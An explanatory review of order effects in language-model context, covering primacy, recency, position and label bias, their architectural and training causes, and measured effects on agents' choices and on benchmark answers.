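# Order effects in language-model context and how they bias agents' choices

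## Which parts of an agent's context come in an order

An order effect is a change in a language model's output caused by rearranging the same content, when the order carries no relevant information. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and people now use such models to choose answers, products and restaurants for them. If the choice of restaurant depends on which one was listed first, whoever arranged the list has influenced the choice, perhaps without meaning to.

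A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output, which can include instructions, questions, documents and images. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. These tokens always come in a single sequence, although Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* loosely defines context as the "set" of tokens included when the model generates output. If a web page shows two restaurants side by side, the model reads one before the other, and some person or program has to decide which comes first. That order affects the output because of how the model is built and trained.

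### A booking, step by step

Anthropic's working definition of an agent is a language model using tools in a loop. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a payment, that the surrounding program runs when the model calls it. The model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again.

Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday at a Mexican restaurant with parking. At the start, the agent's context holds the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model picks the search tool, and the program runs the search and adds a list of twelve restaurants to the context. The model then writes to three of them. Their offers come back one at a time, so the model has to accept an early offer or wait for the rest.

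Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market much like this one in *Magentic Marketplace*, where customers' agents and businesses' agents deal with one another through searches, messages, order proposals and payments. Every model they tested was severely biased towards the first proposal, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The restaurant at the top of the search list and the restaurant that answers soonest are first in different orders, and an agent may be sensitive to one order but not the other.

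The model reads the whole context again at each turn of the loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, which documents the company's coding agent, explains that nothing carries over between requests, so the program resends everything and adds new material at the end. Each request starts with core instructions and tool definitions, followed by notes about the project and then the conversation. This order saves time and money because the provider can reuse its earlier processing only up to the first change in the request, and must recompute everything after it. Material that rarely changes therefore goes first. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a similar order for requests in general, with tools first, then the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then messages. In the booking example, the tool list is near the front and the latest offer near the end because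 this order lets the provider reuse more of its earlier processing.

### Primacy, recency, position bias and anchoring

Primacy is the greater influence of what comes first, and recency is the greater influence of what comes last. Both can apply to material that isn't a set of options, such as the sentences of a review. Position bias is a narrower tendency to choose or use an item because of its position. If the agent favours the top of the list, any restaurant the evaluator moves there gains the advantage. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value or suggestion on a later judgment. If a first offer of 25 dollars a head makes 40 look expensive, the effect comes from the figure itself, and a first offer of 60 would have made 40 look cheap.

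Not all authors distinguish these terms. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses "anchoring" for sensitivity to which document comes first on a page of search results. Under the definitions above, this is primacy, or position bias, because it need not involve an earlier number or suggestion.

The vocabulary for order effects comes from psychology. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read six traits of an imaginary person to 34 students, from "intelligent" and "industrious" down to "stubborn" and "envious", and read the same traits in reverse to another 24. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a "problem" whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch thought the early traits set a direction and listeners fitted the later ones to it, so position in the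 list was not the only cause. Anchoring goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1974), whose subjects gave higher estimates of a quantity after a wheel of fortune had stopped at a higher number. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) added the manner of judging to the theory. They predicted that in short, simple tasks, people who judge once at the end would show primacy and people who revise after each item would show recency, while complex tasks would produce recency either way. Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025) tested this with 159 people who judged evidence from a criminal case. Those who judged piece by piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged a whole set of evidence at a time showed no detectable order effect, contrary to the prediction for complex tasks.

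The direction of a model's order effect can also change with the set-up. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's design for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. Each of 200 pairs described two job candidates with the same six adjectives, with the good ones first for one candidate and the bad ones first for the other. When both candidates appeared in one prompt, GPT-4o picked the one with the good adjectives first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini split evenly, and Claude refused to choose every time, on the ground that the candidates were identical. When each candidate was scored from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave equal scores, but when any of the three models gave unequal scores, it more often favoured the candidate whose good adjectives came last. Gemini did so in 59% of all pairs. Asch read each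 order to a separate group, although Hämäläinen describes his subjects as comparing two people at once. The separate prompts are therefore closer to Asch's design, yet they did not reproduce the primacy effect he found. It is safer to treat primacy as a result in a particular set-up than as a trait of a model.

### Not finding an item, liking its slot, liking its label

If an agent keeps booking the first restaurant on a list when the seventh fits the request better, an evaluator who sees only the bookings cannot tell why.

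The agent may have missed the seventh restaurant, meaning that the relevant facts about it played no part in its choice. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, though some decline more gently than others, and *ChronosAttack* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models use the middle of a long context less well than the ends. An agent can also miss information by never opening the document that contains it. Xiao and Yu recorded which documents their agents opened, so they could separate errors made after opening the document that supported the right answer from errors made without opening it. In trials where a document supporting the wrong answer came first, Anthropic's Opus 5 opened the right document 58 times and never adopted the wrong answer when it did. In the 142 trials where it left that document unopened, it adopted the wrong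 answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them. Making the document easier to find might help Opus 5 but would do little for MiniMax M2.5. This comparison is only descriptive, because the agents chose what to open and the nine-word previews in the search results often gave the content away.

Agents can also prefer a slot itself, which is a separate effect. An agent may have read about all twelve restaurants and be able to report accurately on each, yet still favour the one listed first. Random ordering exposes this bias. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose among songs, and in the conditions with independent choices or weak social influence, each agent saw the titles in its own random order. A preference for early slots therefore favoured different songs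 for different agents and could not favour any one song overall. With independent choices, the random order also made it possible to measure the bias directly, because any surplus of choices at the top had to come from the slot. People showed a stronger position bias than the AI agents did.

The last possibility is that the label itself affects the choice. An agent might favor the option labeled "A" or "1" wherever it appears on the page. Ordinary shuffling cannot reveal this, because whichever option comes first is normally labeled A. In Hämäläinen's first experiment, the candidate whose good adjectives came first was randomly labeled A or B, but A always appeared above B. The random labeling keeps the candidates' positions and labels from biasing the comparison between the two descriptions, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of the label.

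To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its label, an evaluator has to vary the two independently. Two restaurants, Rosa's and Luna, can be arranged in four ways, since either can come first and the first can be labelled A or B. An agent biased toward the first position picks the first restaurant in all four. An agent biased toward the label A picks A in all four, though A comes first in only two. An agent that prefers Rosa's picks it every time. If the first option is always A, only two of the four arrangements occur, and the evaluator can't tell a position bias from a label bias. This problem is easy to overlook in agents because the labels may be identifiers, such as the numbers 1 to 12 that a search tool gives its results.

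### Which orders an evaluator may shuffle

Before choosing how to reorder anything, an evaluator has to know what each order in the context means. An order is arbitrary if an item's position gives no relevant information about the item, as with tools listed alphabetically. An evaluator can shuffle only this kind of order without changing the question. An order is informative if position is evidence about the item, as in a ranking by relevance, and chronological if it records when things happened.

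| Part of the context | In the booking | Usual kind of order | Who or what sets it | What shuffling does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | "Which of these four restaurants?" | Arbitrary, except on natural scales such as times or prices | Author of the question | Leaves the question as it was |
| Tool definitions | Search, message, book, pay | Arbitrary, often alphabetical | Tool provider and the agent's developer | Leaves the question as it was, at some cost in reprocessing |
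| Search results | Twelve restaurants | Informative | Search engine or booking platform | Removes evidence about relevance |
| Retrieved documents | Menus and reviews | Informative if software sorts them by relevance, arbitrary if a user attaches them | Retrieval software or user | Depends on who arranged them |
| Worked examples | Two model bookings in the instructions | Arbitrary, unless they build on one another | Writer of the instructions | Usually leaves the question as it was |
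| Offers | Replies from three restaurants | Chronological | Each restaurant's speed and the platform's message queue | Changes who answered first |
| The agent's own history | Searches and messages so far | Chronological | The agent's actions, and the program that stores and trims them | Creates a record that could not have happened |

Tool lists are the clearest case of an order that is arbitrary but fixed. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, adopted a deterministic order for these lists, with caching as the stated purpose. *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic (#2611)* is a code change to a working agent that had kept its tools in a data structure with no reliable order. The fix sorts them by name. This saves money, but it probably also changes how a position bias would show up. While the order varied,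 a bias toward early tools would have looked like noise between runs. Once the order is alphabetical, the bias favors the same tool every time. Some tool lists are not wholly arbitrary. In Anthropic's system, tools that the model finds by searching are added to the conversation at the point of discovery, so they appear in chronological order.

Worked examples and the premises of an argument also tend to come in whatever order their author wrote them, but that order can still do harm. *ChronosAttack* cites earlier findings that the order of examples can make the difference between strong performance and chance-level performance, and that an order that suits one model does not carry over to another. The order of documents may be arbitrary or deliberate. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that model-written summaries of several news articles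 lean towards the article that came first. That lean is an order effect if a user pasted the articles in at random, but it might be good judgment if an editor had put the most reliable article first.

This difficulty is sharpest with search results. An agent that favours the top of a relevance ranking is using evidence, and an evaluator who shuffles the ranking removes that evidence without the agent knowing. Xiao and Yu avoid part of the problem by inventing the facts. Their search tool returned a fixed first page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral, and only the order of the right and wrong ones changed. The experimenters therefore knew that rank was unrelated to truth, but the agent may not have, and it could have favoured the first result out of a habit that works well with ordinary search engines. The experiment shows that order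 changed the answer, but not whether the agent was irrational. An evaluator who cares about that could tell the agent that the order is random.

Chronological parts can also be reordered, but this takes more care. An evaluator cannot put a restaurant's reply before the message that prompted it. But if the restaurants' reply speeds depend only on network delay, the evaluator can randomly choose, before the run, which restaurant answers first. This changes only the order of the restaurants, and the sequence of events remains possible. If a quick reply is a sign of good service, or an early offer expires, the swap changes the problem the agent faces.

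The agent's own history can't be reordered as freely. A search result has to follow its search, and later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Programs also edit the history. Anthropic describes how Claude Code, when its context fills up, replaces the message history with a summary and continues with that summary and the five files it used most recently. Xiao and Yu changed the content of histories but kept the order the same. They gave agents either ten earlier steps that led to a dead end or ten neutral steps of matching shape and length, then checked whether the agent switched to a productive line of search. Across nine models, the dead-end history lowered the switching rate by 0 (MiniMax M2.5) to 63.5 percentage points (Alibaba's Qwen3-Next). The history's content caused this effect, so it falls outside the definition of an order effect, even though that content came earlier in the agent's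 context.

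## Why a model's output depends on position

Shuffling a list of restaurants changes the computation a language model performs on it, even though the restaurants are the same. Most language models are transformers, which keep a row of numbers, called a representation, for each token in the context and revise these representations in a stack of layers. For each token, an operation called attention scores the other tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in a weighted average of their representations. Parts of this design favour some positions even before training, and training adds further positional biases.

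### The causal mask

A causal mask limits attention so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could simply copy it. In a list of twelve restaurants, the model therefore builds its representation of the first with no information about the other eleven, while its representation of the twelfth can reflect a comparison with all the rest. If those two restaurants swap places, the model makes different comparisons.

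The mask also gives early tokens more routes into the output. For example, if each token in a three-token context spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the last token's representation after one layer is one third from each token. The second layer averages evenly again, but half of the second token's representation now comes from the first token, so the first token's share of the last token's representation rises to 61%, against 28% for the second and 11% for the last. After three layers, the shares are about 79%, 18% and 4%.

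In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network made only of attention layers, with some limits on the size of its weights, the first token's share of the influence on the output approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains. They also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, even though the match was equally likely to be in any position.

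Residual connections seem to be the main reason large models do not collapse onto their first token in this way. A layer in a real transformer adds the result of attention to the old representation instead of replacing it, so each token keeps much of its own content. This favours recent text, because the model predicts the next token from the last representation in the context. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, treated each layer as a blend of the old representation and the attention average, and measured the proportions in ten trained models. They compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence, meaning how much a small change to that token alters the probability of the predicted next token. Both tended to be U-shaped, high at the start and end of the context and low in the middle. Across 30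 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. Without residual connections, it was 0.62.

The U-shape can appear without training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer network with random weights, where the most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential. After training, the ratio was about 1,000. Chowdhury calls the shape inevitable, a stronger claim than other theorists make. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that the mask can amplify early positions and residual connections can preserve a bias towards late ones, but that neither alone forces a U. The results are compatible because Chowdhury's derivation combines the two. However, that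 derivation assumes that attention is spread evenly, which is only true before training.

Influence also differs from recall and choice, since an untrained network has a U-shaped influence curve but can't retrieve anything. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and task performance for future work. Measurements of trained models also disagree about whether depth strengthens primacy. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each input position affects the next-word prediction at each layer, and found that recency grew steadily with depth while primacy was slight and faded. These results may differ from those of Wu and colleagues because the paper used short texts and a different measure, but the disagreement is still a reason not to infer an agent's preferences from its number of layers.

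### Attention sinks

Trained transformers often put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, even when those tokens carry little meaning. Wu and colleagues connect these sinks to the mask. The usual formula for attention weights never gives exactly zero, so some information can always pass from the first token to every later one. Their theory fits an earlier observation that, in models where each token can attend only to a window of nearby text, the sink forms at the start of the whole context and not at the start of each window.

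The booking agent's context starts with the tool definitions, and the restaurants come much later. An attention sink on the first token therefore cannot by itself explain why an agent prefers the top of a list. A similar effect may occur on a smaller scale within the context. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, the trained network showed spikes of influence at the boundaries, with a smaller U-shaped pattern between them. If the same happens with lists, the model would favour the items at the start and end of each one. Chowdhury's evidence comes from one network with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

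### Position encodings

The mask gives a model only rough information about order, so designers usually add a position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each token of distance, so the attention weight shrinks exponentially with distance. Another, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that produce the scores by an angle proportional to position. According to Wu and colleagues, this also tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, but much more gradually.

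Within a layer, these encodings favour recent tokens, but over many layers the mask counteracts this. For the ALiBi-style penalty, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers and m is the penalty. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, that is about 228 tokens. Doubling the layers doubles the distance, while doubling the penalty reduces it to about 108. These numbers are only illustrative because the formula leaves out residual connections. Still, they show why the same pair of offers might produce a primacy effect in one model and a recency effect in another.

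### What training rewards

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave an early model, GPT-J, lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and found that it best recalled those at the start (primacy) and end (recency). Janik argued that the model had learned this pattern from the way people write. Two versions of the Pythia family of models, trained differently, both showed primacy but differed in how consistently they showed recency, which is some evidence that training plays a role.

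Training experiments can test this more directly. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights on tasks from research on human memory. Each model read a list of 64 random nouns. In free recall, it had to return the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to return only the last n items, with n drawn between 1 and 7. It therefore needed the last noun in every trial, but the seventh from last only when n was 7. A combined task required both answers.

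Free recall produced primacy in the order of the models' answers, which tended to start at the beginning of the list and move forward. The training targets were in shuffled order, so they did not reward this pattern. Accuracy showed no primacy because all three models recalled nearly everything. Running span produced recency, which is less surprising because the task put more weight on the end of the list. After training on the combined task, the GPT-2 models recalled both ends better than the middle. Llama still recalled almost everything, but began its answers from either end.

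Salvatore and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The models read a list of symbols, then a short run from it, and filled in the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to the maximum when the runs came from anywhere in the list, and also when they came mostly from late in it. When each trial included one run of each kind, the GPT-2 models had a pronounced U-shaped accuracy curve across list positions, and Llama had a much shallower one.

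Primacy under free recall most needs explaining, because the task treated all positions alike. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that the cause was one-way processing, in which early items affect how later ones are processed but not the reverse, as in GPT-2. They therefore trained two other kinds of network on the same task. A recurrent network, which also processes items one way, reading them one at a time and carrying a running summary forward, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer with a separate encoder for its input, had a flat recall curve and was about equally likely to start recall from any position. Its encoder has no causal mask, so every noun's representation can draw on the whole list, and the first noun has no special role in building the others. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy requires both one-way processing and a demand to recall everything. That is plausible,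 but T5 also differs from the other networks in ways besides lacking a mask, and one network of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule.

They also tested attention sinks by disrupting layers in which at least one attention head put at least 80% of its attention on the first token. This removed the primacy effect and lowered free recall across the whole list, but did not significantly affect running span. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage. The sinks thus seem to help models retrieve material from a whole list, and not to be just a side effect of the architecture. Llama was less affected than the GPT-2 models, and its accuracy did not fall significantly in the symbol task with runs from anywhere in the list.

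These tasks are artificial, and it is unclear how far ordinary training text places the same two demands on a model. A chat model plausibly faces both, because a good reply depends heavily on the latest message and sometimes on an instruction near the start.

### Models without attention

State-space models read tokens in sequence without attention and update a fixed-size memory, part of which fades at each step. This fading should favour recent text, so primacy in these models needs another explanation.

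*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested two models built on the Mamba architecture, the larger with seven billion parameters. Each model read a list of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then answered a question about one of them. Recall was again best for statements at the start and end of the list. Information faded very slowly in a small set of memory channels, concentrated in a few layers, and this preserved the earliest statements. Disabling those channels as the model read the first statement sharply reduced recall of it, while disabling the same number of random channels had little effect. The latest statements were recalled well because they had gone through the fewest updates and so had faded least. Much of that advantage disappeared when the experimenters put random tokens between the list and the question.

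These models had learned from ordinary text, so their primacy effect might still come from human writing. Morita (2025) avoided this problem in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* by training an older state-space model, S4, only on random integers. The network was given a list of integers, then classified various integers by whether they had been in it. It was most accurate for the earliest ones and showed no recency effect. Primacy therefore requires neither attention nor exposure to human writing.

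But one-way processing is not enough to produce primacy. Morita also trained an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, on the same task, and it was equally accurate at all positions. Salvatore's recurrent network showed primacy on a different task, so whether a recurrent network develops primacy probably depends on its design and its task.

### Option labels

Apart from responding to an item's position, a model may also have a prior for certain labels, so that it tends to answer "A" or "C" before considering the content of the options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models 1,000 four-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the labels. A 30-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often.

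To test whether the bias came from position or label, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels while leaving the options in place, and separately removed the labels. On one benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied across labels with a standard deviation of 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with none, so most of its bias was towards labels. The 30-billion-parameter Llama model still had a clear position bias without labels. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, preferred different letters, so label preferences do not simply reflect how often each letter is the right answer in the training text.

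Numbering the options may also make a position effect hard to identify. Morita notes that an earlier experiment on primacy numbered its options in order, so the model may have favoured small numbers, which are more common in text, rather than early positions.

### Quality gap plus position bonus

A simple model of an agent's choice is more useful to an evaluator than these causes, which can't be used to calculate the agent's bias from its design. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer is proportional to the prior for its label multiplied by the probability the language model assigns to its content. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and position can be treated in the same way as the label.

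Suppose an agent chooses between two restaurants. Let d be the quality gap, meaning the log-odds of choosing Rosa's over Luna on content alone, and let b be the bonus for being first. The log-odds of choosing Rosa's are then

- d + b when Rosa's is first
- d − b when Rosa's is second

and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the log-odds. A bonus of b = 1 multiplies the odds of the first option by about 2.7. It has these effects:

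| Quality gap d | Rosa's chosen when first | Rosa's chosen when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The bonus is the same in every row, but its effect on the choice is more than ten times as large in the top row as in the bottom row. The same agent will therefore show a large order effect when tested on near-equal restaurants and almost none when one restaurant is clearly better. Near-ties are probably common, since a search for Mexican restaurants with parking returns places that all roughly fit.

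The table applies to an agent that samples its choice according to these probabilities. If the agent always takes the more probable option, order decides the outcome whenever d is between −1 and 1 and makes no difference outside that range.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure among its top choices and has a position bias. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested the role of uncertainty. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, judge each of 20 options separately, so that order could not matter, and used these judgments to measure how sure it was. They then showed it all 20 options together in two different orders. The model changed its answer on more than a third of questions when its top option had less than 80% of the probability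 in the separate judgments, and on 7% when its top option had at least 99.9%. In over 90% of the changes, at least one of the two answers was among the model's top three.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets this pattern differently, arguing that always picking the first of two options is a strategy that models learn for expressing indifference when they have to choose. Its evidence is that averaging a model's choices over both orders gives better predictions of its other choices. But the additive model also predicts this improvement. With d = 0, the average of 73% and 27% is 50%, and the bonus could come from the mask or a label prior rather than a learned strategy. The evidence does support the weaker claim that an agent with an order effect can still have real preferences.

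The additive model is only an approximation, and Huang and colleagues' results show where it fails. A probability of 99.9% corresponds to log-odds of about 7, so a bonus of 1 could not have overturned those answers, yet 7% of them changed, though the separate judgments may not match the model's preferences when it compares options side by side. The failure is clearer in a second test, where Huang and colleagues rotated each list through 20 orders, so that every option took every position once, and averaged the log-probabilities. If each position had a fixed bonus, averaging would cancel it exactly, and shuffling the list beforehand could not change the answer. Shuffling still changed about 10% of answers in one set of questions and 11% in another. The bonus must therefore depend partly on which options are next to or before one another, as one would expect from a causal mask, which lets each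 option's representation draw on the options above it.

The bonus also varies with the length of the list. In Lin, Seth and colleagues' *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose among 5 to 160 options, and their preference for early ones grew with the number of options. It persisted when the experimenters reversed the numbering, so small numbers were not the cause. The correct answer displaced the wrong answer that the model had previously favoured less often when the experimenters inserted it further down the list. Attention offered no simple explanation for the preference. With 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more to later options, but both chose mostly from the top. An estimate of b from lists of five restaurants may therefore not hold for lists of fifty.

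## How much order changes answers to questions

Order effects are easiest to measure when a question has a known right answer and the model receives all the material at once. Several such studies in 2023 found large effects. In Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle*, models answered questions from a set of documents, only one of which held the answer. They did best when that document came at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to choose labels listed early in the prompt. On multiple-choice tests, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' scores substantially, and Zheng and colleagues found the preferences for particular letters described above.

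Those models are long out of date, and newer studies seem to disagree about how much of the effect remains, largely because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with the options reversed. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. Accuracy may be all that matters to someone comparing two models on a benchmark, but someone asking a single question wants to know whether a different order would have changed the answer.

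### Accuracy by position

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested each model on about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. Each model took the test four times, with the right answer always labelled A in one run, B in another, then C, then D. They also repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment with 20 documents, placing the document containing the answer at five different positions. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

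| Model | Options, answering directly | Options, reasoning first | Same, largest gap in four other languages | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) | 2.1 |

In English, the larger models' accuracy depends little on where the right answer is, especially if they write out some reasoning before choosing. With 20 documents, their accuracy gaps between positions are small enough to be chance, since each comes from only 500 questions. Small models are more sensitive to position. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that in a test of 40 questions, the position of the right document affected Gemma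 3 4B more than the number of documents did.

The results in the other languages show that a model that is stable in English can be unstable in other languages. The rest of the prompt also affects the gap. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples without reasoning, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points, perhaps because some letters were the right answer more often than others in the examples. Option A always came first in these tests, so the gaps combine position bias with label bias.

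Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering have almost no position bias. However, they measure bias as an average over many questions, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

### Changes in individual answers

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, counted how many questions got different answers when material was reordered. In May 2026 they tested 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and let the commercial ones reason before answering. They presented each question in six orders and counted it as changed if any of the six answers differed. They reordered five kinds of material: answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, and sequences that mixed text with images. They left out image questions that referred to position, such as those about "the second image",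 because reordering would have changed the right answer.

| Model | Options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed text and images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
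| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini Pro 3.1 was the most stable of the 18 models, but its answer still changed on about one question in eight. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted a question as changed if even one of its six answers differed from the rest. When only one differs, just a third of the possible pairs of runs disagree. Testing more orders can only raise the rate, so a figure from six orders is not comparable with one from four.

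Some of the changes also have nothing to do with order, because commercial models can answer the same input differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. To estimate this noise, Paruchuri and colleagues gave the two Gemini models the same order six times. On questions about medical images, Gemini Pro 3.1 changed its answer to 3% of questions when the order stayed the same and 10% when it varied. On medical exam questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini Flash 3 changed its answer to 15% when the order stayed the same and 21% when it varied, so noise alone could account for most of its changes. The researchers did not run this control on the Claude and ChatGPT models. They also ran a rougher check on all six commercial models, taking the majority of three answers for each order, and the rates moved by no more than four percentage points.

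The column for mixed text and images is the least certain, because another model judged whether the answers agreed. On questions with short known answers, this method put the Gemini models' rate of changed answers 5 to 11 points higher than a direct comparison did.

A model can change many of its answers when the options are reordered and still be about equally accurate wherever the right answer appears. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They rotated the options so that each one took every position once. On MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer to 23% of questions, but its accuracy was almost the same for every position of the right answer. This can happen when a model prefers early options on some questions and late options on others.

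Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason first raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and cut the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions from 5.6 points to 0.8. Reordering still changed its answers on 53% of questions, compared with 55% without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy by position would have missed these changes.

Answers can also become more stable without becoming more accurate. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer each MMLU question in its own words before seeing the options, then match that answer to one of them. The share of questions on which reordering the options changed its answer fell by 7.6 percentage points, with no detectable change in accuracy. When a text-matching program chose the option instead, order could not affect the result, but accuracy fell sharply for every model. The program had trouble matching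 freely worded answers to the options.

They also found that when a test uses only one order, low accuracy at one position can come from the questions that happen to have their answers there. In one of their methods, models scored each option without seeing the others, so option order could not matter. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions whose right answer was D was still only 77.4%, but it rose to 82.6% when they excluded questions with options such as "all of the above". A model cannot sensibly judge such an option alone, and when it was the right answer it was almost always in position D.

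### Answers that are right in every order

Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right under every order tested. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) measured it for three small open models on questions about images. They tested every possible order of the options, so a question with four options had 24 orders.

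With lettered options, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 40.3% on V\*, a test of small visual details, but got just 7.3% of questions right in every order of the options. Guessing would average about 36% on this mix of two-option and four-option questions, so the 7.3% partly reflects how few questions the model could answer without guessing. When Cheng and colleagues removed the letters and scored the text of each option instead, the model's average rose to 46.6% and the share it got right in every order rose to 28.3%.

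Without letters, a better model kept more of its accuracy. On A-OKVQA, a test of everyday knowledge about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 84.6% accuracy and answered 76.5% of questions correctly in every order, so it retained 90% of its accuracy (76.5 / 84.6). On V\*, it retained 84%.

Swapping two large blocks of a prompt can hurt consistency more than shuffling four answer options. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on V\* with the question placed before the image and after it. The model averaged 50.8% accuracy but answered only 32.5% of questions correctly in both orders, a retention of 64%.

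A model's choice can change even when the right answer stays in the same position. In one example, LLaVA had to name the cartoon character on a clock, and the right answer, Mickey Mouse, was always the second option. Reordering the other three options changed its answer to Bugs Bunny, whether or not the options were labelled with letters. This supports the earlier finding that an option's advantage depends partly on the options around it as well as on its position. A test that moves only the right answer will miss some of these changes.

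### Long contexts

In results from 2026, how much models neglected the middle of a long text depended heavily on the model and on what surrounded the important passage. Earlier work had given the impression that models neglect the middle of any long text.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on school maths problems placed either at the end or in the middle of a long context, with 50 problems in each condition. When the rest of the context was about 64,000 tokens of solved maths problems, moving the target problem from the end to the middle changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 by at most four percentage points. Accuracy fell from 100% to 68% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and from 96% to 8% for its predecessor, MiMo-v2-Flash.

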